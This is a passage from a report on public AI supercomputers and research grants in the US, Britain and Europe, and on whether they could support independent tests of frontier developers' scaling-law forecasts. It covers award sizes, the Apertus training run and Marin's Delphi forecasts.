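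The shortfall in money for chips is harder to measure, because NSF buys computers through other programmes and NAIRR users share them with other scientists. The biggest purchase is Horizon, a supercomputer that TACC runs for NSF as part of the new Leadership-Class Computing Facility. An NSF official described the facility as an investment of over $400 million, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). Horizon's 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, which are newer and faster than the H100, were operational by July 2026. TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, says the facility will provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large-scale work, but scientists will also use it to simulate earthquakes, galaxies and viruses. Even if the whole investment counted towards NAIRR, it would be about a fifth of the $2.25 billion that the Task Force wanted for resources.

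Companies provide much of the rest. NSF lists $30 million in support from NVIDIA, including $24 million of cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Some contributions are for specific research topics. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Model access and credits like these can help with capability tests but cannot pay for a training run.

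Corporate gifts have also proved unreliable, as Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2020. The slide deck *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026. Offers from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, were still open. A team planning a year-long series of training runs would be safer on a government machine, because changing the training recipe or chip halfway through could spoil the comparison between small and large models.

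NSF asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to study its computing programmes. The resulting 2026 report, *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, found that the number of researchers relying on these systems and the cost of hardware were both rising rapidly, "outpacing public investment". The finding covers all of NSF's scientific computing, but NAIRR draws on the same machines. If the finding is right, competition for large awards will probably get worse even as the machines get faster.

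### How a team gets computing time

A researcher can apply to NAIRR in four ways. A research award suits most projects and lasts up to 12 months. A start-up award gives a team up to three months on one machine to test its code or estimate how much computing time to request. An educational award is for courses. In a "deep partnership", a company or other supplier works closely with selected teams on subjects it has helped choose.

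Applicants for a research award must work in the United States, usually at a university or non-profit organisation, and their project must involve AI. They submit a proposal of up to three pages that describes the goal, the computing method, the time needed and the team's experience. At least two reviewers read it. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may reduce the request or move it elsewhere. Dahan says that applicants hear within three months and that getting access to the machine takes another one to three weeks.

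The application process is fast by the standards of research funding, and a three-page proposal is enough to describe a scaling experiment. Reviewers look for a feasible method, a justified estimate of compute, and a team that has worked at a similar scale before. The last requirement could be a problem for a university group that wants to train its first large model. Such a group can first apply for a start-up award through an online form and get a decision within two weeks. It can then train the smallest models in its scaling ladder, measure the utilisation it achieves, and use the results in a full application.

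The matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply access to their models, so a team planning to check one of their claims might not want them to see its proposal. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its non-government partners. The protection doesn't last long, because NAIRR publishes the names of successful applicants and information about their awards, but by then the team has its computing time.

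Projects must also make their research products openly available. This requirement suits a public test of whether loss follows a power law, because other researchers should be able to inspect every run. But a company willing to share its secret data mixture with one trusted team would be unlikely to let that team publish it, so checking OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast with the original training recipe would probably have to happen elsewhere.

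NAIRR awards computing time but not salaries, so a team has to pay its engineers from another grant. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, says that federal policy in 2026 funds compute while cutting several programmes that pay for people. It notes that NSF has terminated many awards and reduced the expected number of new graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500. A university group that wants to run a scaling test may now find it harder to hire an engineer than to get computing time.

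### What an award is worth in FLOP

NAIRR has not set a fixed limit on research awards. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a worthwhile project that needs more time than its chosen machine can spare moves to one that has enough, subject to availability. In practice, the available hardware limits the size of awards. Dahan's slides list five government-funded systems with H100 chips or the closely related Grace Hopper version. Together they have 1,360 such chips, and the largest group, at TACC, has 608. Running a single training job on all of them for a year at 40 per cent utilisation would provide about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. NAIRR shares these machines with other programmes, and no single team could expect more than a small part of that total.

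An ordinary award is far smaller. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that David Baker, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar6 to train AI models of proteins. If these were hours on single A100 chips, the generation before the H100, the award came to about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If they were hours on whole servers with three A100s each, as supercomputer centres often count them, it came to about 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Either amount could train a good set of small language models, but neither would be enough for the 10^22 FLOP run needed to check the power-law forecast.

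Other awards would cover the power-law test, for which one team needs 12,000 GPU-hours. Granted reports that NVIDIA's contribution gives a team at least four servers for a month or more. With eight H100 chips in each server, that would be about 23,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice what the test requires. DeltaAI, one of the government-funded machines, has 456 H100s and could supply the 12,000 GPU-hours in just over a day.

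The largest award with a published limit is for time on Horizon, and researchers apply for it directly to TACC. For the machine's first six months, TACC offered each team between 125,000 and 500,000 units, according to *LCCF Allocations*. One unit is an hour on a server with two Blackwell GPUs, so the maximum was one million GPU-hours. Each GPU has a peak speed of about 2,500 teraFLOPS at 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. At 40 per cent utilisation, the maximum award would provide about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

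| Award or gift | Chip time | Training compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's award, if counted in single-chip hours | 5,000 A100 hours | 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Four eight-chip servers for a month | 23,000 H100 hours | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Smallest early award on Horizon | 250,000 Blackwell hours | 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Voltage Park's whole gift to NAIRR | 1,000,000 H100 hours | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
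| Largest early award on Horizon | 1,000,000 Blackwell hours | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

A team with the largest Horizon award could spend 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP training a model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, leaving about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for smaller runs. If the largest of those smaller runs took 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolation factor would be about 290. This would be a serious test of forecasting at a size few academic groups have reached. The final run would occupy 1,000 chips for about 34 days if the team could sustain about 10^15 FLOP per second on each chip.

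Winning such an award would be difficult. TACC asked applicants to show that they already had peer-reviewed research funding, needed a machine this large and could use it efficiently. Independent experts ranked the proposals, and NSF had final approval. The best proposals were to receive close to what they requested, and lower-ranked ones much less. TACC accepts either a single large run or a high volume of smaller computations as a reason for needing Horizon, so a scaling ladder would qualify. It expected most requests to be much smaller than the maximum. Later awards will last a year, and applications will open once or twice a year.

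A larger award may exist within NAIRR. Granted describes a deep partnership with the Leadership-Class Computing Facility that puts selected teams on "thousands of GB200 GPUs", the type of chip in Horizon. NSF's overview of NAIRR and its announcement of the operations centre don't mention this track, so it is unconfirmed. TACC's rules let researchers get Horizon time through NAIRR but don't give the size of those awards. A team using 2,000 of the chips would get about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, somewhat more than the largest direct award, but much less in a few days.

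In 2025 Voltage Park promised to donate one million H100 hours to NAIRR, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. NSF said the donation would support a diverse range of projects in science, engineering, health and climate. Divided equally among 900 teams, it would give each only about 1,100 hours, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. At its estimated capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could supply the million hours in about 35 minutes.

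The gift is still useful, since most scientific projects don't need to train a huge language model. But NAIRR would have to give most of the million hours to one team to support a test above 10^24 FLOP, and hundreds of other applicants could fairly complain. Tests around 10^22 FLOP avoid this conflict because a power-law test would use only 1.2 per cent of the gift with one team, or 3.6 per cent with three independent teams.

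### What the supported teams did

NAIRR started with 35 projects. Bruch puts the total after two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators, across all 50 states. NSF reported over 800 research projects when it announced the operations centre. Bruch's figure therefore seems to include people who used the machines for teaching, and shouldn't be read as 900 research experiments.

Most of the publicised work uses AI to study other subjects. Bates describes a University of Michigan project on materials for energy storage and a University of Illinois project that helps deaf students follow science videos. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) describes an award for training a large model of turbulence. The NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* featured projects on cervical cancer treatment, farm robots, nuclear power and space weather. These are sensible uses of public chips, and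 they support the worry that users of a shared machine will spend their time on their own research.

Some projects study language models themselves. Doctoral students at the University of Utah evaluated whether compressed language models, which need less memory and computing power, remain accurate and trustworthy. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists projects from a partnership between NAIRR, IBM and a group of open-source developers, including work on interpreting models that handle both text and images and on making AI agents more reliable.

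The project closest to a scaling test is Hubble, a set of open language models for studying how models memorise their training data. Researchers from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute trained versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages into the training text and measured how well each model memorised them. A passage that appeared a fixed number of times was less likely to be memorised when the rest of the training text was larger.

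Hubble shows that a NAIRR project can run controlled training experiments of the necessary size, although it did not test a developer's claim about loss. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of six, more than twice the compute of the largest run in the proposed power-law test. The team also trained matched models with and without the inserted passages, which takes more care than training one model and reporting its score.

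None of the projects in these accounts checked a frontier developer's scaling claim. The accounts cover only a small share of the programme, and NSF has reason to feature projects that appeal to the public, so one of the other projects could have tested such a claim. Given the size of the machines, a test at frontier scale is much less likely.

NSF lists four goals for NAIRR: faster AI research and discovery, a larger AI workforce, greater use of public and private resources, and progress on "AI interpretability, security and trust". Verifying developers' claims is not listed, though the last goal is broad enough to include it. The Task Force came closer in 2023, when it named AI auditing, testing and evaluation among the areas that NAIRR could help. A call for proposals in May 2024 also invited work on AI safety and reliability, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot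 Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024).

A scaling test would still be eligible. Dahan's examples of suitable projects include benchmarking existing models and scaling up model training, and the review criteria for research awards don't require a novel result. The larger problem is that NAIRR relies on researchers to propose projects. Nobody at the operations centre is responsible for choosing an important claim, finding a team and reserving the chips. NSF could change this fairly cheaply by inviting proposals for scaling tests and setting aside perhaps 50,000 H100 hours a year, enough for the three-team experiment and some repeat runs.

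### Other American public money

NSF also supports large open models directly. In August 2025 NSF and NVIDIA announced $152 million for a project led by Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to build open models for science. NSF is contributing $75 million, more than twice its five-year award for the NAIRR operations centre. NVIDIA is contributing $77 million, which includes servers with its Blackwell Ultra chips. The project also supports researchers at the University of Washington and the University of Hawaii at Hilo.

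Ai2 is a natural choice because its OLMo language models are fully open, so an outsider can examine how the loss changed during training or repeat part of the work at a smaller size. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the whole Voltage Park gift.

The value of the award for scaling research depends on whether Ai2 keeps training models from scratch. Adapting another organisation's pretrained model can produce a useful scientific tool for much less money, but the original developer keeps the early loss curve and the small runs used to plan the model. Other groups could train open models from scratch, as the Marin project already does, but few have the chips or the staff. If public money is meant to support independent tests of scaling, funders should ask for training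 logs and small-scale runs as well as a capable final model.

NSF's newest programme is less directly useful. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which bring together universities, local governments, companies and charities. According to Granted, NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each over five years. The money pays for coordination and training, and members have to supply their own computing power. A hub could therefore help a smaller university use a neighbour's machine, but the programme won't add many chips.

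Some states are paying for their own computers. New York's Empire AI, announced in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, runs shared computers at the University at Buffalo for a group of universities and research institutes in the state. Its members could use them for scaling tests without competing in a national programme. In California, a 2025 state law, SB 53, created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute but left the decision on construction funding for later.

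Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice, a planned Department of Energy system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, 25 times as many as Horizon. In ten hours, it could supply the million GPU-hours of the largest early Horizon award. Argonne is building it with NVIDIA and Oracle, chiefly for the department's own researchers, so an outside team would first need the department to treat testing developers' claims as part of its scientific work.

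## Public AI supercomputers in Britain and Europe

Europe's largest public AI machines are big enough to repeat a frontier training run from a few years ago. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. The GH200 combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU, so its peak training speed matches the H100's. For testing a scaling claim, the total size of a machine matters less than the share a single project can use. Britain mostly divides its capacity into small awards, while Switzerland let one project use thousands of chips for months in 2025 to train Apertus, a fully open language model.

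### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, companies and public bodies time on government-funded supercomputers. It opened in July 2025 with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn, a machine with 1,024 Intel chips, at the University of Cambridge. A year earlier, Isambard-AI was still under construction and early users had access to only about 400 of Dawn's chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The chip counts had not changed by April 2026.

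Cambridge launched Dawn's replacement, Zenith, in June 2026. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) puts its cost at £36 million and its performance at roughly six times Dawn's. Since 15 October, applicants have chosen between Isambard-AI and Zenith, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the main British public funder of research. Zenith uses AMD chips, so an hour on one of them provides a different number of FLOP from an hour on an Isambard-AI chip.

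Official figures for the cost of the programme vary. The contract notice in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* gives £250 million for the first two machines, while *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for researchers, gives £300 million. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on the two sites by 2030, according to its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different periods. In the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs Bristol's supercomputing centre, values each GH200 at about £25,000, which puts Isambard-AI's chips alone at about £136 million.

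In January 2025 the British government promised to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030 and committed an extra £1 billion. The largest purchase announced so far is a £750 million national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. A separate £750 million will pay for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. If the twentyfold target is measured from Isambard-AI alone, it equals about 109,000 of that machine's chips, or 6 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

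Some of the new capacity will not suit training new models. Hazell writes that £400 million of the AI supercomputer's budget is for specialised chips, including £150 million for inference chips, which run finished models.

### JUPITER and the EU's AI factories

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, opened in September 2025. It was the first European machine to perform 10^18 operations per second at the 64-bit precision that scientific simulations use. It cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. Half came from EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, and half from the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

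By October 2025, EuroHPC had also selected 19 AI factories. Each combines a supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, smaller companies and researchers use it. JUPITER hosts one of them. EuroHPC offered companies a fast track with up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, and a more demanding route for larger requests. Scientists apply through separate calls. The factories' main purpose is to help European companies build AI products, so a team that wants to check another company's claim would have to justify the work as research.

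In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for planned AI gigafactories, and it later described up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even with H100-class chips, one site could supply about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation, 18 times as much as Isambard-AI. Private investors are supposed to pay for much of the construction and will want a return, so the capacity open to independent researchers will depend on the terms governments negotiate.

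### Whole machines and single awards

A single training run that used all of Isambard-AI for a year would perform about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. An entry-level award on the same machine provides about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less. The table applies the same conversion to the other machines and to the main British awards, assuming that teams use their awards on Isambard-AI.

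| Machine or award | Chip time | Training compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, one year | 210 million GPU-hours | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Alps, one year | 94 million GPU-hours | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Isambard-AI, one year | 48 million GPU-hours | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| AI for Science award | 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Innovator award | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 7.1 × 10^22 to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
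| Rapid Access award | 20,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gateway award | 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

At 40 per cent utilisation, Isambard-AI could match outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute in about three and a half months, Alps in 54 days and JUPITER in 24 days. In about four months, JUPITER could reach 10^26 FLOP, which is more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. These are best-case times, because they assume one job uses every chip and nothing breaks.

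The Gateway award is open to academics, companies and other British organisations, and a team must use its hours within three months. The award falls slightly short of the 12,000 GPU-hours that one team needs for the power-law test described earlier. A team that has used more than 90 per cent of its award can request one top-up of 50 per cent, which would be enough, but the team would have to start its largest run before knowing whether it could finish. A safer plan is to use 5,100 GPU-hours on the small models and limit the final run to about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which fits in the original award.

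UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within about a month. Its staff and officials from the business and science department sort applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first. If there is not enough for every application in that tier, officials choose partly at random and favour people who have not used AIRR before. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again partly by lottery. A researcher may apply more than once, but each project must stand alone, so a team cannot easily build a large experiment out of several small awards.

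The criteria suit a scaling test less well than NAIRR's do. Assessors ask what is new about a project's use of AI and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. A team checking whether a published claim is true may struggle to answer either question, even though the scheme explicitly covers benchmarking and algorithm testing. The team could accurately present the work as research into reliable forecasting methods, but checking the developer's claim would then become a secondary aim.

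A company that specialises in testing AI would also need money of its own, because British subsidy rules limit how much of a business project's cost the free computing time can cover. For industrial research, the limit is 70 per cent for a small firm and 50 per cent for a large one. Universities are exempt from the limit, but the award does not pay salaries at universities or companies.

Larger awards come through occasional calls. The Innovator call, which closed in January 2026, offered at least 50,000 GPU-hours, more than the three-team power-law experiment needs. Its stated purposes included developing new algorithms, and partnerships between research teams were welcome. It was probably the British scheme best suited to a scaling test.

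The AI for Science award could support far more. A million GPU-hours would be enough to repeat the training of the largest OLMo 2 model, and would use only about 4 per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity over six months. But the call reposted by Startup Networks gives priority to subjects such as nuclear fusion, medical research and materials science. It also mentions AI-driven research, which mostly means using AI to make discoveries in other fields. A language-model scaling test would therefore fit the call poorly, even though this is the only British award large enough to reach 10^24 FLOP.

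British researchers train language models on these machines. McIntosh-Smith says training a large one from scratch was not possible in Britain before Isambard-AI. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, was one of the first groups to use it. The project builds models for Welsh, Cornish, Scots Gaelic and other languages that developers of large international models often neglect. The government's AI Security Institute has also run experiments on Isambard-AI.

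### The evaluation of the British programme

In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. According to the contract notice on BidStats, the firm was hired for £265,224 to examine whether the programme had improved access to computing and led to more science, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The evaluation covers the machines' construction and first period of operation, when it is still early to judge most of those results.

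*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics called the speed of construction "remarkable" compared with other government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey of users, the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

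The survey is decent evidence that the service works for people who receive time on it. It is weaker evidence of what the machines added, because respondents judged their own results and had an interest in the programme continuing. A survey of users also cannot show how many good projects never started because the available awards were too small. A scaling test at 10^24 FLOP could easily be one of them.

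London Economics concluded that capacity had met demand during the period it studied, but that newer allocations were starting to strain it, particularly those for Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives computing time to the start-ups it invests in. The University of Bristol reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed and that the machine has had close to 4,000 users in its first year. The two accounts may use different measures, since a machine can have enough chips for the projects officials admit even when they turn many applicants away.

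Small projects are unlikely to be the main cause of the strain. If all 414 university projects had received a full Gateway award, they would have used 4.1 million GPU-hours, less than 9 per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Setting aside 50,000 GPU-hours for scaling tests would take about 0.1 per cent of that capacity.

The machines are also ageing. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A fixed award of hours supports the same amount of training each year, while frontier developers keep adding chips.

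### The forecast of demand

The government published a forecast of demand by another consultancy, Technopolis, alongside the evaluation. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates that Britain currently needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours of AI computing a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, about 30 times as much. It also estimates that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of current demand for advanced computing. National facilities account for just under a third of academics' use.

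These numbers are inconsistent. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year. Meeting even the lower estimate of current demand would take 3.8 million H100 chips running continuously, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 15 per cent may be a share of users or survey answers rather than of hours. Either way, the totals are too doubtful to use in planning a machine.

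The forecast draws on a survey of people who used or expected to use advanced computing for AI. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, circulated the call for responses, titled *High-performance computing for AI*. Technopolis warns that the way it invited respondents probably gave too much weight to current users of national facilities, which would exaggerate how much British AI research depends on those facilities. It would also leave out groups that had given up on experiments they could not afford, so the survey could miss demand for large scaling tests while overstating demand for AIRR as a whole.

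### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) to train the language model Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. No ordinary British award would allow such a training run. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. The team also released its code, intermediate copies of the models and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

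The rule of six gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24, about a third of outside estimates for GPT-4. In 2022 the BigScience project used far less compute, about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, to train BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters but was trained on only 366 billion tokens.

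The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model used about 6 million GPU-hours, six times the largest British award and more than any competition for small grants could have supplied. CSCS, a partner in the project, supported it with a grant of computing time to the Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind the model.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how CSCS made room for the Apertus training run. Alps uses software to divide its chips into separate clusters for different groups of users, such as weather forecasters and AI researchers. Engineers can move chips between clusters by relabelling and reconfiguring them, without changing the cabling. During the Apertus run, the AI cluster had about 1,500 nodes with four GH200 chips each, more than half of the GH200s in Alps.

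Training began on 2,048 chips and later moved to 4,096. CSCS created a special queue for large jobs, kept spare nodes ready to replace broken ones, and let each job run for up to 48 hours. Each job queued the next one, which resumed from the last saved copy of the model. CSCS could expand the cluster when a release deadline approached, or keep the run going slowly when other urgent work needed most of the machine.

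Sharing the machine still caused problems. Other users' jobs slowed the common file system, and training speed varied until engineers moved the data to faster storage. Preparing the text put so much load on storage that other users temporarily lost some access. Teams competing for a supercomputing prize also needed time on the machine. Other problems came from outside. When the project contacted huge numbers of websites to check whether their owners had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack, and a storm interrupted the supply of lake water that cools Alps.

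The large runs lasted from March to early August 2025, after preparations that began in 2024. Engineers from CSCS, NVIDIA and the manufacturer HPE spent much of that time finding faults that appeared only at scale. One was a bug in the Linux kernel, fixed in 2022 but still present in the version CSCS had approved. Few university groups could have traced these faults alone, which supports Besiroglu and colleagues' argument that academics lack engineering skill as well as chips.

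The accounts also show that 40 per cent utilisation can be optimistic for a large run. Apertus achieved about 32 per cent, using 6 million GPU-hours for 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say this count leaves out failures, downtime and slow early running. With those included, they estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That would lower utilisation to about 21 per cent, and a team that had budgeted for 40 per cent would run out of time a little over halfway through. Smaller runs should lose less, because a job on fewer chips has fewer failures.

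The team tried to save time by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Training became about 26 per cent faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and to 16-bit arithmetic.

### What Apertus revealed about scaling

The Apertus papers report scaling experiments, but these measured speed rather than loss. Running the same job on 4,096 chips was about 80 per cent as efficient as running it on 32. This result helps in estimating the cost of a test, but it is not evidence about scaling laws.

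The small runs in which the team chose its recipe are more relevant. It trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time. A new optimiser lowered the loss from 2.037 to 2.002, and a new activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) lowered it to 1.997. A 3-billion-parameter model with all the successful changes reached a loss of 1.843, compared with 1.906 for a standard design, and needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens to match its result.

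The team then compared its recipe with that of OLMo 2, using the same training text in the same order, which was possible only because Ai2 had released OLMo 2's data. The Apertus recipe matched OLMo 2's loss with 46 per cent fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters, and with 30 per cent fewer at 7 billion. The smaller saving at the larger size may mean that some of the advantage disappears with scale, or it may reflect poor settings, but two sizes are too few to tell. The larger Apertus model became briefly unstable early in training, and the team thinks a lower learning rate would have helped.

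The team used its small runs to choose a recipe, not to forecast the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, so none of this work tested a scaling law. The team could have attempted such a forecast, and the extrapolation would have been impressive. The 3-billion-parameter run took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the final run took about 3,700 times as much.

The larger model's final loss is also hard to place on a scaling curve. The team kept the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowered it over the last 1.5 trillion tokens, which normally makes the loss fall faster. It did so for the 8-billion-parameter model but made little difference to the larger one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's peak learning rate too low, and say that the tight schedule left no time to work out how the rate should change with model size. If the rate was too low, the same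 recipe could have achieved a lower loss, and someone comparing the model with well-tuned smaller ones might mistake the effect of a bad setting for a slowdown in scaling.

Outsiders can still use the project's released models to measure how loss falls with more data at a fixed model size, without repeating the whole run. Because the learning rate stayed constant for so long, a tester could take several intermediate copies of a model, finish training each one by lowering the rate over another 300 billion tokens, and compare their losses. At the 32 per cent utilisation that Apertus achieved, each extra run would take about 12,600 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 111,000 for the larger one. In Britain, a Gateway award with its top-up would cover one extra run of the smaller model, and an Innovator award would cover one of the larger.

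## How an open scaling test is run: the Marin project

The Marin project has several times forecast a model's final loss from small runs, which the Apertus team never tried to do. Marin develops language models in public, publishing its code, data sources, experiments and training logs as it works. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024. Open Athena, a non-profit that wants to bring frontier-scale AI to academia, took it on about a year later and now employs its ten full-time staff.

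Marin's first two sizeable models could not have served as scaling tests. According to Marin's retrospective on the first, which had 8 billion parameters, the team did not plan the training phases in advance and reacted to changing timelines and data. The team also made changes while training the second, which had 32 billion parameters, partly because the loss became unstable. Adjusting the training along the way is a reasonable way to build a good model, but a forecast needs a fixed recipe so that it is clear what the small runs are supposed to predict. Marin's first proper test was Delphi, a set of models and a scaling law released in May 2026.

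### Delphi, step by step

A recipe for a single model can be a list of settings, but a scaling ladder needs a rule that turns any compute budget into a model size, an amount of data and a learning rate, because settings that suit a small model can spoil a large one. The model card for one of Marin's small runs, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, gives the rule. Every model has the same basic design and is trained on the same mixture of three public collections of web pages, computer code and mathematical writing. The rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor alone cuts the rate to about 19 per cent of its reference value. The Apertus team did not have time to work out such a rule.

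With the recipe fixed, Marin trained models at a series of compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on one H100 chip at 40 per cent utilisation. At each budget it tried several model sizes, training the larger models on fewer tokens. One model at 3 × 10^20 FLOP had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens. The largest Delphi run used about 25 tokens per parameter. If the same ratio is best at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the ideal model at that budget has about 1.4 billion parameters and is trained on 35 billion tokens. Models far from the ideal, like the one with 6.7 billion parameters, still help to locate the best size.

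Marin then fitted a scaling law to the smaller runs. It held out the best-sized models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP to test the fit, and trained repeats with different random starting values. The stated extrapolation factor of 300 implies that the largest run in the fit used roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Marin then preregistered its forecast, much as researchers register a medical trial in advance. This keeps a team that knows the result from going back to drop an awkward small run, choose a different formula or measure loss on a different text, each of which would shift the prediction slightly. A team could still register several forecasts and advertise the best one, but this is harder for Marin because its failed runs are as public as its successful ones.

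Finally, Marin trained the large model to test the forecast. According to its model card, *About Delphi*, the model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. Its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast.

This is an excellent result, and better documented than OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, though OpenAI claimed an extrapolation factor of 10,000. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writes that Delphi's scaling laws allow the team to predict models 300 times larger within 0.2 per cent. That figure comes from one forecast of one run, though Hall's wording suggests a known margin of error. Marin's next two forecasts were less precise.

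### Forecasting benchmark scores

Delphi also forecasts scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the HumanEval programming problems that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Small models' scores are almost useless for predicting these directly, because models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score close to what guessing would achieve. The probabilities they assign to correct answers still improve smoothly in that range.

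Suppose, for example, that on a multiple-choice question a small model assigns a probability of 20 per cent to the correct answer and 40 per cent to a wrong one. A somewhat larger model assigns 30 per cent to the correct answer and still assigns 40 per cent to the wrong one. The larger model is clearly better, but both choose the wrong answer and score zero.

Marin therefore forecasts in two steps. It first fits a scaling law to a smoother measure to predict how the large model will do on that measure. The measure is the log-probability of each answer choice for multiple-choice tests and the loss per byte of text for tasks where the model writes its own answer. Marin then converts the prediction into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi suite. The curve is flat near the guessing rate, rises steeply in the middle and flattens again near full marks.

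The second step makes the benchmark forecast a weaker test than the loss forecast, because it assumes that Delphi models turn probabilities into correct answers in the same way as the outside models, which learned from different data. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the first step also becomes a large error in the score. The Delphi model cards report the 0.2 per cent error for loss only and none for the benchmark forecasts, so the success on loss does not show that the capability forecasts were accurate. The models have also had no reinforcement learning.

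### The 129-billion-parameter run and Snowball

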